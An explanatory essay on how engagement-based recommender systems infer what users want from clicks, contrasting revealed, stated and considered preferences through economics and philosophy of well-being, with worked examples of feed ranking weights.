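# Revealed and considered preferences, and what clicks show about what users want

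## How a recommender system reads a click

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Such systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and pick the suggestions on YouTube and Netflix. Most of them use a user's engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares, likes and time spent) to predict what the user will probably engage with next, and place those items near the top. This design relies on the assumption that somebody who clicks on an item wants it and wants more like it. That is often true, but what people click on can differ from what they say they want, and both can differ from what they would choose if they knew more and had more self-control.

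### From the newest post to the likeliest click

The older reverse-chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, without inferring what the user wants or predicting what they will engage with. Most large platforms now rely mainly on engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how likely the user is to engage with them. Twitter and Instagram both switched to this method in 2016, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

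Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that recommender systems use engagement because every post in the feed gets an immediate response, even if the user only scrolls past. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about contented users who come back, but neither goal helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. The order of posts matters a good deal because few people reach the bottom of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

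Companies used to rely more on asking people what they liked. Netflix at first tried to predict how many stars a customer would give a film, and in 2006 it launched a million-dollar competition for that task. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, describe how the field then gradually moved from ratings to behaviour, which is far more plentiful and predicts further behaviour very well. They quote Xavier Amatriain, who concluded from experience at Netflix and elsewhere that behavioural signals "almost always" beat explicit ones. *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the field also favoured behaviour because it avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, on which one person's four stars may be another's three, and because it reflects what users do, whatever they say.

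Engagement-based ranking also keeps people on the platform. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed, and Cunningham and colleagues report that over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe a similar result from Twitter, saying only that users' revealed preferences, the ones an observer infers from their choices, appear to favour the ranked feed. Time spent is itself a form of engagement, so a company that judges its ranking by time spent is only comparing one behaviour with another and hasn't shown that users like the ranked feed better.

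### The weighted sum

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so the steps are unusually easy to follow. In its documentation, X (2026) describes a system that first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It throws out duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked authors. A model then takes the user's history of engagement and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen separate actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting and lingering, and also blocking the author or reporting the post. Finally the system combines the predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it:

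$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $i$ on this post, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. The formula multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking algorithms across the industry typically have a sum like this at their core, though a full system often has hundreds of further terms and corrections.

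The model learns the probabilities from data. A company sets the weights by deciding how much a reply should count relative to a like, and data on who replies to what can't settle that by itself.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights that X released in August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20, a tap on "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. One report therefore doesn't cancel out 468 likes, as some readers concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it would have little effect without a very large weight.

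The weights keep changing. In early December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows the code, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. But replies had a high value before any of these figures. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*.

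### Two posts and a reply

An example with invented numbers shows what a heavy weight on replies can do. A woman cycles to work over her town's only bridge, and the system has to rank two posts for her. One is a neighbour's guide to pruning apple trees, the sort of post she enjoys and sometimes clicks "like" on. The other is a stranger's demand that the town ban cyclists from the bridge. She dislikes it and, if asked, would say she doesn't want such posts in her feed, but she occasionally replies to one.

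| Action | Weight | Probability, pruning guide | Probability, bridge post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| "Not interested" | −40 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The pruning guide scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.32. The bridge post scores 0.02 + 1.20 − 0.40 = 0.82, so it ranks first. Cutting the weight on replies from 10 to 1 reverses the order, because the guide then scores 0.23 and the bridge post −0.26. The two posts tie at a weight of about 5.5.

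Every probability in the table could be exactly right. She really is twelve times as likely to reply to the stranger as to the neighbour, so a more accurate model would not change the bridge post's rank. The problem is the weight on replies, which counts her reply in the post's favour. The "not interested" button is meant to catch such cases and would work if she pressed it more often, but Cunningham and colleagues note that users often make little use of such controls.

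If the cyclist replies to the bridge post, her reply joins the history that the system uses for its next predictions. Sun, in *Beyond Collaborative Filtering*, draws this loop as a diagram in which the system offers three items, the user picks one, and the system chooses the next three in light of that pick. Sun objects that researchers usually reduce this to a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, in which a 1 marks an interaction and a 0 marks none, and then have their models fill in the gaps. The table leaves out the user's mood, the time of day and whatever else went into the decision. It records the cyclist's reply as a 1 for the bridge post, and her next feed may well include a stranger's post about bicycle helmets.

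Companies know that some signals are more reliable than others. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. YouTube then switched to watch time, which was probably an improvement, but the company was still inferring what users wanted from what they did.

### Three senses of "what the user wants"

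A man stops at a station kiosk every morning and buys a pastry, though a bowl of fruit stands next to the till.

His *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that an observer infers from his choices, in this case pastry above fruit. Economists have a formal theory of when choices imply such a ranking, but the kiosk's receipts are enough to illustrate the basic idea.

His *stated preference* is what he says he wants when someone asks. Standing on the platform with a pastry in his hand, he says he would rather eat fruit in the mornings. He may mean it, or he may be giving the answer that sounds respectable. It counts as his stated preference even if he has barely thought about it.

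His *considered preference* is what he would choose with full information about the options and with self-control. Suppose he knew how he would feel at eleven o'clock after each breakfast, knew that the kiosk also keeps a pot of porridge behind the counter, and could ignore the smell of butter. He might then pick the porridge, which appears neither in his receipts nor in his answer, or he might equally pick the pastry. Some philosophers hold full-information accounts, which identify a person's good with what the person would want under roughly these conditions. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly. Purchases and answers are both evidence about it, but either can mislead.

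Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. Milli and colleagues say that such a system treats engagement with an item as a sign that the user wants to see it. As an alternative, they explore asking users about each post and ranking posts by these stated preferences.

When what users say and what they do disagree, it is not obvious which to believe. Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest that users may not understand their own desires, so a system should ignore what they say and follow what they do. Or users may be unhappy with what they do and wish to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will entrench the habit they want to lose. The behavioural record looks the same in both cases. In a 2014 talk that the paper cites, Neil Hunt of Netflix said that the company's key metric, people watching films, could not distinguish a customer who got value from the service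 from one who was addicted to it. Ekstrand and Willemsen want recommenders to serve users' "better selves", which comes close to considered preference, though they give no formal definition.

### From a click to a want

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) identifies the assumption behind modern recommenders, which is that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value. As an inference, this becomes *the user clicked, so the user wants more of this*, where "clicked" stands for any kind of engagement. When "wants" means more than "will probably click again", the inference holds only if four things are true.

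1. The user noticed the alternatives.
2. The user knew enough about the options they noticed to compare them.
3. The user acted with self-control.
4. The user engaged because they wanted the item, and not for another reason, such as to oppose it.

The requirements of notice, knowledge and self-control follow from the definition of considered preference. If they hold, the click is at least a choice the person would stand by. Notice is easy to overlook because a platform's logs record which items it delivered, not which ones users noticed. The available options that a person notices and weighs before choosing make up their *consideration set*, which can be much smaller than the feed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news, therefore distinguishes between what readers say they prefer, what the system logs as shown to them and what they click on, and argues that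 none of these can stand in for another.

The requirement about reasons is of a different sort. It concerns what the choice was a choice *of*.

Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. For example, the cyclist with the snapped brake cable opens a video on how to replace it after reading the description. She is in no hurry, and she wants to learn. She never scrolls to a much clearer video two screens further down. She did want a video on brake cables, but her click is no evidence that she prefers the one she opened to the one she missed.

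A user might also weigh three headlines calmly and open "Bridge to close for two years" because she wants news of her local bridge. The article turns out to be about a bridge in another country. She chose wrongly only because she didn't know which bridge the headline meant.

A viewer starts the fourth episode of a series at midnight, although at nine she had decided to stop after two. She knows the series well, has considered the alternatives, including going to bed, and is watching because she enjoys it.

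The reply to the bridge post is the most awkward case because it can be a good decision. Suppose she reads the whole post over lunch, with plenty else in view, and sets aside ten minutes to answer it because she thinks a false claim about cyclists should not stand. Looking back, she would do the same again. She prefers answering the post to ignoring it once it is in front of her, but she may not want it there in the first place, and the ranking decides whether she sees it. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes a similar complaint in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), saying that people engage sometimes from agreement and sometimes from anger, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more.

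If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true. The cyclist might want more of the series by any standard, and not only at midnight, but the click is no longer a good reason to think so. Even if all four premises are true, it's unclear what "more of this" refers to. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys likes the Grammys, the artist or the dress.

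No recommender depends on a single click, and over thousands of clicks, random errors such as slips and misread headlines cancel out. The cyclist's replies are not random, though. She is far more likely to reply to a post that annoys her than to one she enjoys, and each reply raises the predicted probability that she will reply again.

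## Revealed preference: what a choice can show

Economists were inferring what people want from their choices long before recommender systems existed. They made this inference into a formal theory in the 1930s, but economists and philosophers of economics still disagree about what it shows.

### Samuelson's fresh start

Economists once largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure. On this view, a man prefers pastry to fruit because pastry gives him more pleasure. But nobody could measure pleasure accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto therefore urged his colleagues to settle for rankings, which show that the man likes pastry better but not by how much. These rankings still described what was in his mind. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice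 alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that the empirical foundations of economics looked shaky if it depended on a quantity that nobody could measure. Samuelson therefore hoped to derive the accepted results about demand, such as how purchases respond to prices, from restrictions on observable choices. He derived some of them, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest by adding further restrictions. This showed that the new theory had the same implications for demand as the theory of ranked preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options that the person would choose over others.

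Economists now fit utility functions to the choices they have observed and use them to predict choices they haven't. Beck points out that the revealed preference programme was meant to eliminate utility but ended up producing the tools for calculating it. Ranked feeds similarly use a model fitted to past likes and replies to predict future ones.

### The weak axiom on two menus

Choices imply a ranking only if they are consistent. The basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses $x$ from a menu that also contains $y$, they must never choose $y$ and not $x$ from a menu that contains both.

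In symbols, let $C(A)$ stand for whatever the person chooses from menu $A$. This is usually one option, but it can be several if the person would be equally happy with any of them. For any two menus $A$ and $B$ that both contain $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{if } x \in C(A) \text{ and } y \in C(B), \text{ then } x \in C(B)$$

In consumer demand theory, a menu is the set of all baskets of goods that a shopper can afford at the day's prices. The station kiosk has a shorter menu. It sells pastry and fruit on Monday and adds porridge on Tuesday.

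| Monday: pastry or fruit | Tuesday: pastry, fruit or porridge | Weak axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Pastry | Pastry | Obeyed |
| Pastry | Porridge | Obeyed |
| Pastry | Fruit | Broken |

Let $x$ be pastry and $y$ be fruit. In all three rows the man takes pastry on Monday when fruit is also on offer. If he takes fruit on Tuesday, the axiom requires him to take pastry too, and he doesn't. Taking porridge on Tuesday is consistent with the axiom, because porridge wasn't on Monday's menu. An observer could write down a complete ranking from the middle row, with porridge first, pastry second and fruit last, but no ranking fits the bottom row.

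But people can break the axiom for good reasons. In an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing to be polite. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, in which a visitor would rather stay for tea than go home, but goes home when the host offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. The same can happen in a feed. When the cyclist is offered the guide to pruning apple trees, she reads it and keeps the app open. If the same screen also shows the news that the town's bridge has collapsed, she ignores the guide and closes the app to phone her sister. She has chosen the guide over closing the app in one case and closing the app over the guide in the other, though nothing is wrong with her reasoning.

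Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An economist could make the dinner guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with fruit to spare" as different options. But the economist would need some knowledge of manners to draw that distinction, and couldn't get it from a list of what she took.

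### Three claims under one name

People who appeal to revealed preference may have any of three claims in mind:

1. A person's preferences are nothing but patterns in what the person chooses.
2. A person's choices are evidence of their preferences.
3. A person is better off for getting what their choices reveal that they prefer.

One can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Choices might be evidence of preferences without being preferences, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A choice can also show what someone prefers without being good for them. The cyclist may spend her lunch break answering the bridge post to help other cyclists, knowing that she would have enjoyed the break more without it. Beck also distinguishes a stricter claim, that economists should consider *only* choices as evidence, which would rule out asking people what they want. Whether choices deserve more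 trust than statements is a separate question.

The idea that preferences are just patterns of choice is a kind of behaviourism. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) define behaviourism as the view that talk of preferences and beliefs in social science only redescribes what people do. They defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons.

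Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, had attacked the behaviourist reading decades earlier. As *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports his argument, behaviour can "reveal" a preference only if there is an inner state to reveal, so the theory still depends on mental states. A given piece of behaviour may not express that state, because people sometimes act strategically. For example, a man may click "like" on every post by a touchy cousin to keep the peace at family dinners, even though he finds the posts tedious. A behaviourist can answer that "revealed" is only a label, but would then have to say that the man prefers his cousin's posts, since he reliably clicks "like" on them.

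Economists usually assume that revealed preferences are also *normative* preferences, meaning the ones that represent a person's true interests, according to Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) in *How are Preferences Revealed?*. Sen complained in 1977 that economists give a person one ranking and expect it to describe his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. He wrote that anyone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. People choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition. Including those concerns in a ranking makes it better at predicting choices but worse at measuring how well the chooser's own life is going.

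### The wrong bottle

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Daniel Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought they had good reason to want testable theories but were wrong to conclude that such theories mustn't refer to anything subjective. Beck cites him as a source of one of the two standard objections to the theory, that a choice depends on a person's beliefs as well as their preferences.

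A man wants a drink of apple juice. Two identical bottles without labels stand on the table, one of juice and one of cider vinegar. He takes the left-hand bottle, which holds the vinegar. What he takes depends on two things, assuming that he expects each bottle to hold something different:

| What he wants | What he believes is in the left-hand bottle | What he takes |
|---|---|---|
| Juice | Juice | Left |
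| Juice | Vinegar | Right |
| Vinegar | Vinegar | Left |
| Vinegar | Juice | Right |

An observer who sees him take the left-hand bottle can rule out two of the four rows. In the remaining two, he has opposite preferences. The observer has learned only that he wants whatever he believes is in that bottle. To conclude that he wants vinegar, the observer must also assume that he knew what the bottle held, which is false.

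A choice is evidence about a preference and a belief together, so an observer can't infer the preference without some independent idea of the belief. Suppose a man takes a bottle of vinegar, thinking it is juice. If a preference is nothing but a choice, he preferred vinegar to juice. That is hard to believe, since he will spit the vinegar out, and it is a poor basis for prediction, since he will take the other bottle next time. He is also no better off for getting what he chose.

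The user who opened "Bridge to close for two years" and found an article about a bridge in another country made the same mistake. Failing to notice an option is a different problem, for which economists have a separate model of limited attention.

### Prediction without minds

Defenders of revealed preference have an answer to the case of the man who chose the wrong bottle. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them, and calls this a "limited mentalism". On that description, the man chose *the bottle he thought was juice* over *the bottle he thought was vinegar*. His choice doesn't show that he likes vinegar, and he won't contradict himself if he takes the other bottle tomorrow. Thoma argues that economists can make this concession and still treat preference as nothing more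 than choice.

Beck doubts that Thoma's proposal works. It requires the description of an option to fit the person's beliefs and to include any feature whose presence or absence would change what the person does. So the description includes what the man thinks is in the bottle and leaves out the colour of the cap. But according to Beck, the only good explanation of why some features change his choice is that his preferences respond to them. An economist who sorts the features is therefore using information about preferences without calling it that. This is a serious problem for explaining what the man did. It matters less for prediction, which only requires knowing that the contents make a difference and the cap doesn't.

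In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that the best reason to leave minds out of decision theory is to keep the theory general, which has little to do with old-fashioned behaviourism. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how. A theory that treats these processes as a black box can cover every case with the same mathematics, provided that the choices are consistent. Researchers have even applied decision theory to rats and pigeons.

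She also argues that mentalists credit people with attitudes they don't have. A woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, a theorist must give her a preference for coffee on days without important meetings and tea on days with them. She probably never formed any such attitude, and a theorist who uses the preference only to summarise what she does need not suppose that she formed one.

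Beck replies that a mentalist can leave just as much unexplained. On a functionalist view, a preference is whatever internal state plays a certain part in producing choices, and nobody has to know how it works or whether the person is aware of it. This view also helps with a case that is handled badly if a preference is only a summary of choices. Suppose an economist sees the woman only on days without meetings and concludes that she always ranks coffee above tea. That conclusion accurately summarizes the choices the economist observed, but it misdescribes whatever produces them and will predict her choice wrongly on the day of her next meeting.

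Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends revealed preference theory by arguing that it can explain choices by showing how many of them fit one pattern, even though it doesn't cite their causes. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that modern versions of the theory escape part of Sen's criticism, but that the criticism still has force outside consumer choice and markets.

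None of this does much to support a platform's claim that it gives people what they want. If "users prefer this post" means only that they would engage with it, then the claim means "we show people what they engage with", which is true but uncontroversial. Software could satisfy a pigeon's preferences in the same sense by learning which of two buttons the bird pecks. The platform presumably means something stronger, such as that users are glad of their feeds or better off with them. To support that, it would have to know what users believed, why they acted and whether they benefited. Thoma has the much more modest aim of defending a way of modelling choices that leaves most of this out.

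Another limit would remain even if a preference were nothing but a choice: a choice shows only what someone prefers among the available options. The cyclist wasn't choosing between a feed with the bridge post and a feed without it, so the reply to the post can't show which feed the cyclist prefers.

In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford retells a starker example from a book by Tom Slee. Two friends are walking in remote country when one falls down a well. The other offers to throw down a rope for a million dollars. The friend in the well agrees, which reveals that he prefers paying to dying. He would still rather have had the rope for nothing, or not have fallen in. The stakes are much lower in a feed, but somebody else has decided the options there too.

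### When revealed and normative preferences part

Beshears and his co-authors, all economists, want to keep using choices as evidence. They name five conditions that make revealed preferences more likely to differ from normative preferences. Most of their evidence comes from pensions, investments and credit cards, but each condition has a counterpart in a feed.

**Passive choice.** People often accept whatever happens if they do nothing. Beshears and colleagues cite four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were enrolled six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. Similar employees thus appeared to want the plan or not depending on the default. Another company required new employees to choose within 30 days whether to join, and its enrolment rate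 was between those under the two defaults. If an app opens on its ranked feed, a user who never changes that setting seems to have chosen it over the chronological feed, but she may not have made a choice.

**Complexity.** Hard problems make people put off a decision, pick the simplest option or misjudge what an option is worth. In one study that the paper cites, participation in pension plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. Two other firms offered a single ready-made package to employees who hadn't joined, and participation rose by 10 to 22 points, although all the old options remained. The cyclist with the snapped brake cable has a similar problem when her search returns sixty videos for different kinds of brake. She opens the one with the shortest title because she can't face comparing the rest.

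**Limited personal experience.** People learn from feedback when they get it. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a holder about a third less likely to pay it the next month. Most of the new holders were evidently paying fees by mistake, not by choice. People can't learn to save for retirement this way, because they can't start again after seeing whether they saved enough. Videos also differ in how much feedback they give. A viewer finds out within a minute that a comedian isn't funny, but someone who follows a series of videos on curing back pain may not know for months whether the exercises help. Even then, he can't tell how his back would have been without them.

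**Third-party marketing.** Some funds that track the same index of American shares charge about ten times as much as others, though they hold essentially the same thing. Differences in service don't explain the range, and Beshears and colleagues attribute part of it to effective marketing. They accept that marketing doesn't always lead to mistakes. Buying Coke may be no mistake for people who enjoy it more when it comes out of a Coke bottle, even if they prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting. But an investor gets nothing for the higher fee. On a video site, the thumbnail is a small advertisement made by somebody who earns money from views. If it shows an astonished face above a half-finished sentence, a click may reflect the appeal of the thumbnail more than the appeal of the video.

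**Intertemporal choice.** When costs and benefits fall at different times, a person can have two conflicting revealed preferences. Beshears and colleagues show this with a simple model in which people count anything in the future at half its value. Take the viewer who decides at nine o'clock to stop after two episodes. Suppose that switching off at midnight will cost her 4 units of enjoyment, and that being rested the next day is worth 6. At nine both are in the future, so she halves both, and switching off looks worthwhile:

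$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = +1$$

At midnight the cost is immediate and only the benefit is halved:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

So she watches another episode at midnight. If she could have set a binding timer at nine, she would have revealed the opposite preference. Neither choice alone shows which preference should count, and the economists conclude that choosing between them requires a further assumption about her interests. A platform without such a timer records only her choice at midnight.

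Beshears and colleagues contrast all this with a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She makes an active choice between two simple, familiar foods, with no salesman influencing her and nothing to regret later, and they see no reason to doubt that she prefers chocolate. They also don't think experts should overrule people whenever one of the five conditions is present. If they had to choose between government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would choose autonomy "without hesitation".

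They do suggest giving more weight to the choices of experienced people, on the grounds that people in a stable environment gradually correct their mistakes. This works for credit cards, where the late fee changes little from month to month. It is less clear that it works for a feed. A user who has spent ten years on a platform has had plenty of practice, but throughout that time the system has been adjusting the feed to her clicks, including the mistaken ones.

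## Considered preference: choice with full information and self-control

Economists can set aside beginners' choices and look at what experienced people choose. Philosophers have gone further and asked what people would choose with full information. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) recounts that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

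The idea of a considered preference belongs to this tradition. It has two conditions, full information and self-control, and a person can meet either one without the other.

### What there is to know

Full information covers which options exist, what they are like and what follows from them. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) gives an example of each. Dave is lonely and would be happier with a cat, but he has never thought of getting one. A man who has never heard an opera believes friends who say it would enrich his life, but he has no wish to go because he doesn't know what opera is like. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic, so she is mistaken about what would follow from having one.

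Knowing what an option is like is very demanding. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up the requirement in stages. The informed person needs the facts and enough intelligence to understand them. Even then, no description of two films will tell someone how each film would affect them. A defender of the idea can reply that the informed person must have experienced the options. This is easy enough with two films, but a choice between whole lives would require having lived all of them.

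The information must also be descriptive. For someone choosing a film, it can include how the film ends and how bored they will be by the middle, but not that the film is the better choice. If it included that, the definition would assume the ranking it is meant to supply. Heathwood therefore limits the informed person's knowledge to "non-evaluative facts".

### Knowing better

Self-control means acting on one's own judgement despite an impulse to do otherwise. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist John Harsanyi, has a pair of cases that distinguish self-control from information.

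Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A would treat it best and medicine B would do almost nothing, but he believes B is the right drug and asks for it. He is doing what he judges best, not giving in to a craving, but he is wrong about a fact. If somebody he trusts corrects him, he will ask for A.

A drug addict knows what his habit is doing to his health, work and family. After careful thought he decides that he would be better off without it, but he seldom has the willpower to resist the urge. He needs help resisting it, not more information about the harm. Harsanyi takes his willingness to seek medical help as a sign that he really does prefer to stop.

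A feed can go wrong because users lack information or because they lack self-control, and the remedies differ. A clearer headline would have helped the reader who wanted news of a bridge closure and opened an article about the wrong bridge. It wouldn't help a viewer who starts a fourth episode at midnight knowing she will be tired at seven. A timer might help her, but it wouldn't help the reader find the right article.

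Having self-control means acting on one's considered judgment, even when that judgment favors indulgence. Harsanyi accepts that an addict might conclude, after careful thought, that he is better off keeping his habit, in which case his informed preference is for the drug. Many terminally ill patients have good reason to want addictive painkillers. Freud, dying in great pain, refused them because he would rather "think in torment" than not think clearly. Nobody in these examples lacks self-control, and neither does a viewer who decides in the afternoon to watch a whole series overnight and then does so.

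### True preferences and cognitive psychotherapy

Harsanyi held that only a person's own wants can settle what is good for them, but also that people sometimes irrationally want things that are bad for them. To reconcile these views, he distinguished two sets of preferences in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's *manifest preferences* are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Their *true preferences* are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind that most favours rational choice. On this view, a doctor who talks Ron out of medicine B is serving Ron's true preferences rather than imposing the doctor's.

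The clause about state of mind covers self-control. Harsanyi left it out of his later definition of "informed preferences", which requires only that the person has the relevant information and makes full use of it. He therefore needed a separate rule for compulsion. He denied that people who wash their hands over and over because of an inner compulsion have a genuine preference for it, and he said the same of people who talk themselves into fashionable tastes. His need for the extra rule suggests that even full information can't replace self-control.

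Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, described a process rather than an ideal state of mind. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a person vividly and repeatedly recalling the relevant facts at the moments when they bear on a desire, with nobody there to praise, scold or reward them. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is rational, in his sense, if it would survive this process or be produced by it. Harsanyi mentions the kind of attitude that might not survive. For example, someone might resent a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher from years before. If he reminded himself each time that the two men share only an accent, the resentment would probably fade.

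A person could try some of Brandt's procedure, which is an advantage over Harsanyi's definition. But the procedure doesn't separately require self-control. If an addict's craving persisted despite every vivid reminder of the harm it does him, Brandt would count it as a rational desire. Harsanyi would still side with the addict's settled decision to stop.

### Why the informed self gives advice

These definitions share a flaw because they depend on what a person would want in an improved condition, and being in that condition can change what the person needs. An essay co-written by crazy88 on the forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know the session times. This person would benefit from looking them up, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no wish to look. If the good is whatever the informed version would want,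 looking up the times is worthless to the person who doesn't know them.

Heathwood discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Griffin. Griffin might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but giving him caviar now would not benefit him. Philosophers call this sort of mistake the conditional fallacy.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), kept the informed self but used it differently. He imagined an actual person, A, and an improved counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Railton looked to what A+ would want A to want "were he in the actual condition and circumstances of A" (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007), rather than to what A+ wants for himself. On this account, the informed filmgoer wants his ignorant self to look up the times, and the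 gourmet can want the untrained Griffin to have something he likes.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him more. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want the liquids. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that Railton also expected people's wants to shift on their own toward what is good for them. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may want them next time without working out why.

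The self-control condition needs the same correction. Suppose a woman watches videos until one in the morning unless she sets a timer. With perfect self-control, she could stop after ten minutes and would have no use for the timer. But if she were choosing with perfect self-control on behalf of her actual self, she would set it. A considered preference must therefore be defined as what a person would choose, with full information and self-control, *for themselves as they are*.

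Railton didn't explain how A+, the informed self, should decide what to recommend. Shemmer points out that an informed self might want a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for its actual self, which would show only that it was spiteful. Heathwood imagines an adviser who finds his actual self's ignorance pathetic and wishes him ill. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and that is what Railton was trying to define. This circularity matters less if considered preference is only supposed to describe what a person wants, but someone must still specify which of the person's present goals and tastes the adviser has to respect.

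The philosopher David Enoch has questioned the practice of correcting people's wants. His argument targets the view that things are good for a person *because* the person wants them. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a view of this kind, in which idealised attitudes make things valuable rather than detect value that was already there. Enoch compares wants to a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the watch tracks a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to replace the battery.

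Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives a person an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Organisers of careful ice-cream tastings, for example, have tasters cleanse their palates between flavours so that earlier tastes don't affect their judgement. The organisers can have good reason to do this without believing that there is a correct favourite flavour. The answer is convincing for information but doesn't extend to self-control. Harsanyi's addict already has an accurate idea of the drug, so to discount his choice, one must also hold that his considered judgement represents him with more authority than his urge does.

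Heathwood avoids correcting wants by counting all the desires a person actually has. Suppose a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it satisfies that desire but then frustrates many others, such as his desires to feel well and to go on a hike, so it is bad for him overall. This approach handles the pie case but has more trouble with Dave, who has no desire for a cat, unless his general wish for company is enough.

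### Neighbouring ideas

People's stated preferences can be very different from their considered ones. Ron, if asked, will name medicine B. The addict, if asked at a calm moment, will probably say he wants to stop, and his answer is then better evidence of his considered preference than his behavior is. Asking people away from temptation can remove the impulse, but it doesn't give them information they lack.

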